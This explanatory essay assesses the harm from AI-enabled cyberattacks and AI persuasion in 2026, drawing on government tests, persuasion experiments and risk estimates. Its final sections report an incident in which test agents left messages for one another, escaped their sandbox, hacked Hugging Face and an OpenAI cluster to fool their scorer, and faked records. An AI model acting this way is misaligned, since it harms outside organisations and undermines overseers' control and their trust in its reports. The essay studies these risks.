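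Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Many involve "agentic offensive frameworks", which let an AI model operate ordinary hacking tools, read the results and decide what to try next. The attackers exploited old weaknesses and gained no abilities that ordinary hackers lacked, as International Business Times' *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports. They did become faster, more persistent and cheaper. (AI agents also broke into real organisations' systems during tests in 2026, without anybody telling them to.)

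The most prominent AI-enabled cyberattack so far hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people. Staff detected the attack on 26 November 2026 and took several online services down. The platform for universal credit, the main working-age benefit, came back after six days, but the pension and disability services were still offline then, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026). Payments continued throughout, and the department found no evidence that anyone had lost data.

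Prime Minister Andy Burnham called the DWP hack "an AI-enabled attack", but his office said only that its speed and nature suggested AI tools. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) points out that, as of 1 December, nobody had publicly explained how the attackers got in or whether AI ran the attack or merely helped. On this evidence, the attack was a serious nuisance for people who needed the websites, but fell well short of a national disaster.

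### AI in tests

We know more about what the best models can do in simulations. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds imitation computer networks called cyber ranges and has AI models attack them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company. A newer version of the model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

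AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy, and published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models had no login details and had to gain administrative control of the research systems without human help. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

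The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and one of Windows' main protections was off for technical reasons. The network was small and had no real users. A setup error also gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to reach themselves. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thinks the imitation network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI describes its findings as a lower bound, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

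The test ended as soon as a model had control, so it measured how well AI breaks in but not how much harm an attacker could then do. That harm depends on what the attacker chooses to do with the access. Someone who controls a hospital's network, for example, could steal data or shut down systems that patients need to survive.

OpenAI has published figures for an earlier stage of an attack, finding a software flaw and working out how to use it. Its announcement *GPT‑6 Cyber* (5 November 2026) introduced a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for this work. OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. They also tested it on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. It produced working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for 948 of the 1,724 flaws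 it reproduced, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 working exploits with the same testing system. CNA reported that, according to OpenAI, 588 of the 948 flaws had been unknown.

Most of these numbers come from the company that sells the model, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that independent verification is limited. Mozilla has confirmed the Firefox result. The security company Irregular also found a large improvement when it tested the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate on hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "elite" category.

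### What has kept the damage down

Victims can usually reverse the damage from a cyberattack. After a hurricane, workers have to clear roads and repair tens of thousands of buildings, but a company can often restore its data from a copy. Johansmeyer regards this reversibility as a natural limit on cyber losses. After NotPetya, Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in about ten days. It was also lucky. According to Andy Greenberg's account in *Wired*, the attack wiped all but one copy of the directory that Maersk's network depended on, and that copy survived because a power cut had taken the company's office in Ghana offline.

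Organisations also use different software, versions and settings, so an attack that works on one water company may fail on another. Once attackers exploit a previously unknown flaw, defenders can study the attack and fix the flaw, so a cyberweapon tends to become less effective quickly.

The attackers' motives also limit the damage. Criminals want money, and a gang that blacked out a country would struggle to collect a ransom and would be pursued by police in many countries. Spies want their targets' computers to keep working so that they can continue to read them. A government might want destruction for its own sake, but it has to consider retaliation and the risk that its malware will spread to its own country, as NotPetya did when it infected Russian companies, including the state oil company Rosneft.

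### How those limits could fail

Diversity helps less when everybody depends on the same supplier. The CrowdStrike update disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers in a single morning, disrupting airlines, banks and hospitals in many countries. That failure was accidental, and the company withdrew the update within hours. An attacker who controlled a similar supplier could try to destroy data and backups across its customers at once, and the victims would compete for the same few repair specialists.

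Backups also can't restore physical equipment such as a burnt-out transformer, and a replacement for a large one can take more than a year to arrive. AI models have started to show some ability to find weaknesses in industrial systems. The industrial security company Dragos tested one of OpenAI's models on an imitation power plant and gave it almost no information. The model found two unknown flaws in software that manages protective equipment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The NCSC thinks it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, on flaws that hackers could exploit "at a scale that was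 once unimaginable".

Speed matters because a human team can attack only a few targets at a time. If an AI system can break into a network overnight for $168, one group could attack a thousand networks for $168,000. The group would still need a model without working safeguards, and many attempts might fail, but defenders would have much less time to warn each other. Low cost also weakens the protection that motives provide, because few of the people who want to kill strangers for ideological reasons have had the skills to attack a power grid.

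A long winter blackout, with no water or heating and hospitals running out of generator fuel, could kill thousands of people in one country. A cyberattack that caused this would be at the top of the national rung, far above any on record. To reach the next rung, attackers would have to keep power, water or food distribution down for months in many large countries at once, despite varied equipment, manual controls and emergency repairs. Nobody can rule this out, but no evidence from 2026 comes close to showing that it is feasible. Even then, the survivors would have their farmland, tools, books and engineers. It is very hard to construct a scenario in which the direct effects alone cause permanent ruin, so the case for treating cyberattacks as an existential concern depends almost entirely on what they might lead to.

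### Whether defenders can keep up

The same AI tools can help both attackers and defenders. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that extra investment by both sides may favour the attacker at first, but the defender past a certain point.

In a simple model, a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each independently find a share *p* of them. The defender fixes every flaw he finds, so the attacker can use only those that he found and the defender missed, which is 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*). If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker can use 9. He can use 25 if each finds 50%, 9 if each finds 90%, and about one if each finds 99%. If AI becomes good enough for both sides to find nearly every flaw, the attacker will mostly find flaws that the defender has already fixed.

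This result assumes that finding a flaw means fixing it. In practice, someone has to write the repair, check that it doesn't break anything and install it on every affected machine. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models these repairs as a queue. If a company learns of 50 flaws a week and can fix 40, it will have a backlog of 520 after a year. If AI doubles the number it learns of to 100 a week and it still fixes 40, the backlog will be 3,120. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) calls such flaws "known-and-unfixed" in its subtitle. Attackers with similar tools can find the same flaws, and a published repair may show them where to look.

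The Firefox case is the best evidence for the optimistic view. Mozilla's engineers received reports of the 81 serious flaws with proposed repairs, and quickly began sending fixes to millions of users, most of whose browsers update automatically. Defenders also got GPT-6 Cyber first, because OpenAI restricted it to vetted customers. But the model found these flaws after several earlier generations of AI models had already searched Firefox. Each new model may find more, so defenders will have to keep getting access before attackers do.

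Linux is harder to fix. By the time of the announcement, OpenAI had reported 304 critical findings to the volunteers and companies that maintain the kernel, and work on other fixes was still under way. Once the maintainers finish, the makers of routers, medical devices and factory controllers have to pass the repairs on, and some of these manufacturers will never do so.

Data on actual break-ins also suggest that slow repair is the bigger problem. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites Verizon figures in which attackers exploited a software flaw in 20% of breaches and abused login details in 22%. Google counted only 90 previously unknown flaws that attackers used in 2025. Much of the other exploitation relied on flaws with known fixes that victims had not installed. The NCSC's account of the AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 fits this pattern, and Haigh now advises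 organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days.

Johansmeyer's catalogue gives the optimists some long-run support. More than 80% of the losses came before 2005, and no event since 2009 has cost as much as the average of $14.8 billion, even though the world has become far more dependent on computers. However, the early figures are the least reliable, and the catalogue ends in 2024, before AI could break into a defended network by itself. Over the next few years, well-run technology companies will most likely get safer, while hospitals, councils and small water companies with old equipment and few staff get hit more often. The damage will depend mainly on how many of these vulnerable organisations fail at the same time.

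## How much damage AI persuasion does directly

People persuaded by AI may not know what changed their opinions, whereas ransomware victims usually notice an attack within hours. Most of the good evidence on AI persuasion therefore comes from experiments that compare people who talked to a persuasive AI model with people who did not. In these experiments, the best models shift opinions further in a short conversation than skilled humans do. Nobody has shown that AI persuasion has decided a national election or caused a disaster.

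### What a conversation can do

Kobi Hackenburg, who works at Oxford University and AISI, has led three of the largest studies. The first, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), included 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for one side of the issue, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

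In the average version of the experiment, the AI model moved opinion by 9.4 points. This is the average shift along the scale, not the share of people who changed sides. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

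Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation, a common worry about AI manipulation, made models less than half a point more persuasive. They gave some models the participant's own explanation of his views, and in some cases his age, gender and politics. Telling a model to use facts and evidence helped much more, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could.

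Bigger models were more persuasive, but training mattered more. Ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also took a small, freely available model and had a second model pick its most persuasive reply at each turn. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched one version of GPT-4o. A propagandist may therefore not need the most advanced models, in which case the safeguards on those models would not stop him.

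### More facts, more falsehoods

The number of factual claims a model made best predicted how persuasive it was. Each extra claim was associated with a rise of about 0.3 points in persuasion. But the models that made the most claims also got more of them wrong. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, a model made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate.

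The falsehoods appear to be a by-product of having to produce many facts, because a model presumably runs out of accurate ones. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

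A second study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), tested AI models on voters during the 2024 American presidential campaign and the 2025 Canadian and Polish campaigns. Each model argued for one of the two leading candidates in a conversation of only three to five rounds. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. The effects in Canada and Poland were closer to 10 points, perhaps because voters had firmer views of Donald Trump than of the candidates there. All were larger than the usual effect of a video advertisement.

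Accuracy suffered here too, especially when the chatbots supported right-wing positions, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, their commentary on both studies. This happened even when the chatbots were instructed to be truthful, according to Nature Asia (2025). If the same happened in a real campaign, AI persuasion could spread more falsehoods in support of one side without anyone planning it.

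### Competing with expert humans

A large persuasive effect from AI is less alarming if a competent human could achieve the same. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. The control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

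The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Despite these advantages, they moved opinion by 8.3 points, compared with about 12.9 for the AI models. No individual human had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

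The AI models' advantage came from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the models write short replies at human speed, the models' claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and they did no better than debaters who had had extra coaching. So the models persuaded people by making many arguments quickly, not by using a hidden psychological trick, and a debater who could type at that speed might do the same.

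Participants were poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt the other side had lied. People who cannot tell true claims from false ones have to rely on whoever builds and instructs the model to make it accurate.

### From opinions to actions

Someone more convinced that child poverty is a scandal may still do nothing about it. In the fourth of those experiments, the researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. However, giving away part of an unexpected £1 is a small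 sacrifice.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured petition signing among 14,779 British adults. Signing required going to another website and entering a name and email address. A conversation with an AI model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the next.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The fact-heavy approach was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An experiment that measures only opinions may therefore miss the danger that AI could push people who already hold extreme views to act on them.

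### How much is left later

Persuasion changes a person's vote only if it lasts until election day. Several research teams contacted their participants again to see how much of the effect remained.

| Experiment | Immediate effect | Time until follow-up | Effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political issues, GPT-4o (2025) | Roughly 9 points | 1 month | 36–42% of it |
| Voters' candidate preferences (2025) | About 4 to 10 points | More than a month | About a third |
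| Tuition fees for immigrants, AI chatbot (2025) | About 13 points | 5 weeks | About 5 points |
| Political issues, several AI models (2026) | 12.9 points | 5–10 months | 1.9 points |
| Political issues, human persuaders (2026) | 7.3 points | 5–10 months | None detectable |
| Donations, AI model (2026) | 21.3 pence | 4.5 months | None detectable |

About a third of the effect lasted a month, which is impressive for a chat with a stranger and rules out the suspicion that participants were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Very little was left after most of a year. A single conversation could still matter a week before polling day, but it is unlikely to change anybody's outlook for life.

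### Getting anyone to listen

The researchers paid people to take part in these experiments. Outside the laboratory, a political chatbot has to compete for people's attention with work and leisure. Participants in the voter study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes, so it is unclear whether the same effects would appear in a real campaign.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen et al., 2025), Joshua Kalla and his colleagues at Yale University measured how well chatbots persuade and how hard it is to find an audience. They first compared a chatbot with a three-minute video in which a teacher argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points at the follow-up. In a second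 experiment, the chatbot was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

The researchers then spent $199.74 on Meta's social media platforms to invite people to talk to the chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Including computing, each conversation cost $3.68. If one conversation in twenty produces a lasting change, as in the experiment, each persuaded voter costs $74. Recruiting people through a paid survey site lowered that to $48. They estimated that persuading a voter through YouTube advertisements costs $100, so chatbots look cheaper.

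But this comparison depends heavily on one assumption. The researchers had asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's experimental effect would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. To be cautious, the researchers used 1% for the advertisements, but they assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect. At 14%, an advertisement costs only about $7 per persuaded voter. Applying the same discount to the chatbot raises its cost to between $340 and $530. (The chatbot may deserve a smaller discount, because people who choose to talk to it are probably paying attention.)

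Reaching enough people is a bigger obstacle than cost. When the researchers offered $1 for a conversation, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the offer to half of all American adults would persuade about 57,000 people. That could decide a very close election, but only if they lived in competitive states or districts.

Ben Tappin of the London School of Economics, who worked on all three of Hackenburg's studies, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that a message's effect on a population depends on how many people it reaches as well as how far it moves each of them. A conversation that moves opinion by 13 points but reaches 1% of voters shifts the national average by 0.13 points, less than the 0.3 points from an advertisement that moves opinion by half a point and reaches 60%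 of voters.

Rival messages reduce the effect further. Participants in most experiments heard only one side, but voters in a real campaign hear both. If two parties have equally persuasive AI models and reach the same people, much of the effect will cancel out. The danger is greater when only one side has the best model, or when nobody argues the other side, as in a scam.

### What happened in elections

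Before 2024, many commentators predicted that AI would wreck that year's elections. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) conclude that these outsized effects did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered much more than AI.

Spending on AI-generated advertisements in American elections rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million in the midterms of November 2026, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. One advertisement showed James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon, but he still won. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026).

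The Democrats' landslide doesn't show that AI persuasion fails, because there is no comparable election without the advertisements to measure it against. The advertisements may have gained the Republicans a point or two, or they may have backfired, since many were too absurd to believe. They were also videos, and the experiments suggest that AI is most persuasive in conversation. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, report on a meeting of leading researchers days before the vote and say that basic questions about the technology's effectiveness are still open.

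Foreign governments also seem to have achieved little in 2026. CNA reports that American intelligence agencies found attempts by Russia, Iran and others, but these appeared minimal overall. The analysis firm Graphika studied three China-linked groups of accounts on X and found that most of the attention they received came from within their own circles. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that did better. Its operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Some legitimate outlets published them before OpenAI detected the operation.

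These are only the operations that were detected. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told CNA that others may be discovered much later, and that targets have reasons to keep quiet. A successful operation would probably be harder to find than a clumsy one, so the known cases may make these operations look less effective than they are.

### The sceptics' case

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier make the best-known case that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. AI makes false stories cheaper to produce, but they were never scarce. Demand limits their influence, since most people don't seek them out, and those who do can already find as many as they want. Better quality adds little, because a crude fake is enough for somebody who wants to believe it. The three also doubted that AI would make messages more persuasive by tailoring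 them to each reader. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, their reason is that most recipients don't pay attention to the messages.

The sceptics' argument about attention and their doubt about personalisation have both held up well. Their claim that more persuasive AI content was unproven was true in 2023 but is weaker now, because the experiments with debaters and canvassers have since provided strong evidence for it, at least in conversations.

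Many political scientists remain sceptical. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news, and that lasting changes in public opinion will still be hard to achieve at scale. It makes exceptions for groups with few resources, because AI helps them produce propaganda and monitor people, and for governments that control the development of AI, because they can build their preferred version of events into the technology.

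### The assistant people already trust

That second exception supports a good reply to the sceptics. A propagandist has to find an audience, but hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and some of them discuss politics. People's limited attention therefore protects them much less from a chatbot they consult every day about their health, work and marriage than from a stranger's propaganda. If half of all voters used an assistant that moved their opinions on some issue by one point, the national average would shift by 0.5 points. That is nearly four times the shift in the earlier example, where a conversation moved opinions by 13 points but reached only 1% of people.

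Whoever controls such an assistant could deliberately bias its answers, and outsiders can sometimes influence them too. In October 2026, AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated false claims about Talarico from a Russia-linked fake video, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Jessica Brandt, a former head of the American government's centre on foreign influence, argues there that a chatbot gives such a claim more credibility than any social media post. The incident does not seem to have made Talarico lose the election.

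There is much less direct evidence about long relationships with AI than about single conversations. Chen and colleagues think it very likely that chatbots will become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form one-sided friendships with them, but they did not test this. The debater study leaves this to future research. In an earlier trial, researchers from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, though lonely people may simply use chatbots more. The trial did not measure whether participants' beliefs changed.

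Research on partisan television and news sites might help in estimating the effect of repeated AI persuasion. According to *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), researchers have generally accepted that the effects of such media fade after one exposure but build up over many. For AI, the result would depend on how quickly each effect fades. Suppose a person has one persuasive conversation a month, each adds 13 points, and 40% of the total survives until the next. His opinion would settle about 22 points above where it started, measured just after a conversation. In this example, repetition sustains the effect but doesn't make it grow without limit. Later conversations might also work less well, since he would already have heard the arguments.

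In one extreme case, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend, and its replies had encouraged him when he described his plan. But he was also seriously mentally ill, and earlier that year he had applied to join the armed forces to get close to the royal family. Nobody can say whether he would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot.

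### Why the harm is hard to place on the ladder

Some harm from persuasion is easy to count. In 2024, an employee at the engineering firm Arup paid fraudsters about $25 million after a video call in which AI imitated his colleagues. Such losses belong on the lowest rung, with other harm to individuals. An analyst who has already counted them as cybercrime should not count them again.

Most other harm is spread thinly over many people. If AI persuasion lowered the uptake of a vaccine by one percentage point in a country with 50 million adults, 500,000 fewer people would be vaccinated. If the vaccine saved one life for every 2,000 people who took it, 250 more people would die, which is more than a "moderate" cyberattack kills on the British scale. Death certificates would not record AI's role, and a one-point drop would be easy to miss among all the other reasons people skip vaccines.

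The damage can also build up slowly. Experts told CNA that the worst effect of online campaigns may be deeper division and distrust long after the vote. Pollsters can measure trust, but it was falling long before chatbots existed. About three-quarters of Americans trusted the federal government around 1960, and about a fifth do now. If the figure drops by another two points, AI will be one of dozens of possible causes.

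Even a well-measured change of opinion may not count as harm. One of the Yale team's chatbots argued against raising the American minimum wage to $15 an hour. Someone who thinks the increase would destroy jobs will see each convert as a small gain, while a trade unionist will see a loss. People with opposite politics can still agree to judge the method, for instance whether the AI lied or hid who was behind it. That lets them identify manipulation, but not measure the damage it did.

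AI persuasion also does good. AI models can talk people out of conspiracy theories as well as into them, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could leave citizens better informed if its claims are accurate. Its effect depends on what it replaces. A chatbot that gets one claim in five wrong would leave people worse informed if it replaced a careful newspaper, but might leave them better informed if it replaced a dishonest candidate's leaflet.

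Persuasion ranks below cyberattacks in measured harm, since cyberattacks have a long record of billion-dollar losses. This ranking is uncertain because nobody knows how much harm persuasion is doing now, and a large part of it could go unnoticed for years. The main uncertainty about cyberattacks is how much worse AI will make them.

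## How cyberattacks and persuasion could lead to an existential catastrophe

Cyberattacks and persuasion both rank far below human extinction in direct harm, but their indirect effects could easily matter more. If the $3.5 trillion cyberattack in the Lloyd's scenario also raised the chance of extinction by 1 in 23,000, that extra risk would be as bad as the direct damage, even counting only people alive today.

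Nobody can measure a change that small, but we can trace the steps from a hacked computer or a changed mind to permanent ruin and ask which step is least likely. Every step has to happen, so a long chain can be improbable even when each step sounds reasonable. If a route has four steps and each has a 1 in 10 chance of following from the one before, the whole route has a 1 in 10,000 chance.

### Interference with nuclear weapons

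A hacker could try to launch a nuclear missile, feed false data into a warning system, or cut communications between a government and its forces. Launching a missile is the least plausible of these, because nuclear powers keep launch systems apart from ordinary networks and require several people to act together to launch.

False warnings of nuclear attack have happened without any hackers. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared by mistake on live American warning screens as a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites, found no sign of an attack, and ended the alert within minutes. To start a war this way, an attacker would have to falsify the readings from several independent sensors at once, and keep doing so while people checked them.

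A misunderstanding is more likely to start with an attack that isn't aimed at nuclear weapons. *Escalation through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) argues that the same satellites and communication links often serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A country that hacks them to spy or to win a conventional war may convince its enemy that a nuclear strike is coming. The US 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said the country might respond with nuclear weapons to a non-nuclear attack on its warning and command systems. AI increases this risk by letting more groups attack such systems and leaving officials less time to work out what is happening.

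The weakest step in the argument is from nuclear war to existential catastrophe. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Other researchers think much less soot would rise high enough to do this. Even on Xia's estimate, about three billion people would survive. Ord puts the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 1,000.

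Suppose AI-enabled cyberattacks add one percentage point to the chance of such a war, and one war in fifty ends in extinction. The risk of extinction then rises by 0.02 percentage points, which means less than 2 million expected deaths among people alive today. The added risk of war means 50 million expected deaths. Someone who counts only present lives therefore has a strong reason to protect nuclear command systems, mainly because of the deaths expected from war, not extinction. For someone who also counts ten trillion future lives, the extinction risk matters more, because it means an expected loss of two billion of them.

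### Stolen models

A model's weights are the numbers that a company adjusts during training. A thief who copied them and had enough hardware could run the model without the company's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a RAND Corporation study, lists 38 ways to steal weights, including hacking, bribery and break-ins.

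Terrorists might use a stolen model to design a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. They would still need laboratory skills and materials to make it. To cause an existential catastrophe, it would also have to kill nearly everyone, including people on remote islands and in submarines.

Theft by a rival government is more worrying. A company that is a year ahead of its competitors might plan to spend six months of that lead on safety tests. If a rival steals its newest model, the lead disappears, and the company may skip the tests to avoid falling behind. The theft would then make loss of control more likely, even though the thief didn't intend this.

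Stealing a model might only hasten a danger that would arrive anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon match the hacking abilities of OpenAI's own. If anybody can download an equivalent model a year after the theft, the theft brings the danger forward by only a year, though that year could be valuable if governments and defenders used it well. Stealing a model that nobody else is close to building, such as one that can do AI research by itself, would be much more serious.

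### The Hugging Face incident

In the routes so far, people use AI to attack, but an AI system might also hack for its own purposes. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. He thinks that such AI is possible, that competition will lead somebody to build it, and that making it share its designers' goals is a hard technical problem. If a system's goals differ from ours, power over people is likely to be useful to it, whatever those goals are. Hacking would be an obvious way for a program to get that power, since it could take over computers, steal money and copy itself.

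The closest real event came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which could use tools and work for long periods without supervision. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

The agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared service that OpenAI had provided for installing software. They also exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet, where they found login details that people had accidentally made public. Between 11 and 13 July, they used those details to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, they ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They went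 from one compromised server to administrator-level access in several parts of the company's systems in less than 13 hours.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents assigned work to others, and one organised hundreds. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

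METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts, such as one in Fortune (2026), had said that the agents were looking for the test's answers. Many of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and the agents soon worked out how to generate the correct answers by cheating. But they expected the scorer to check how they had got those answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the agents could have cheated without the attack.

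### How people stopped it

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to an earlier message board, but they decided the tests could continue. On 5 July, staff discovered that the agents had taken control of the shared service as well as overloading it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board the next day.

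Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed nothing until 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. The next day it connected the two attacks, stopped the tests and removed the accounts that the agents had created. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the model behind most of the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

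The delay in identifying the attacker also matters for the risk of nuclear war. It took a week after the attack ended to trace it to a software test in San Francisco. A government that found an intruder in its missile-warning network might have to decide within minutes whether the intruder was a hostile state.

### What it shows about loss of control

The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can break out of a test environment and attack other organisations without anyone telling them to. The agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% quickly joined in. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. About 7% of the agents whose records METR examined had faked part of those records, making it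 look as if they had run one command when they had run another.

It is much weaker evidence that AI systems have a goal of escaping from people. The agents' goal was a good score. In the cases METR saw, they tampered with records to deceive the automatic scorer but gave no sign of trying to deceive human investigators. The faked entries METR found were small, obvious experiments. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent he had traced "wasn't trying to break things". Once people understood what was happening, they shut the agents down within days.

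OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario", which needed impossible tasks, extreme persistence and unplanned communication together. In its later experiments, giving a model the instructions and software that ordinary customers get could make it more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside its task. This is encouraging, but a hundredfold improvement won't prevent a rise in break-ins if companies soon run a thousand times as many agents.

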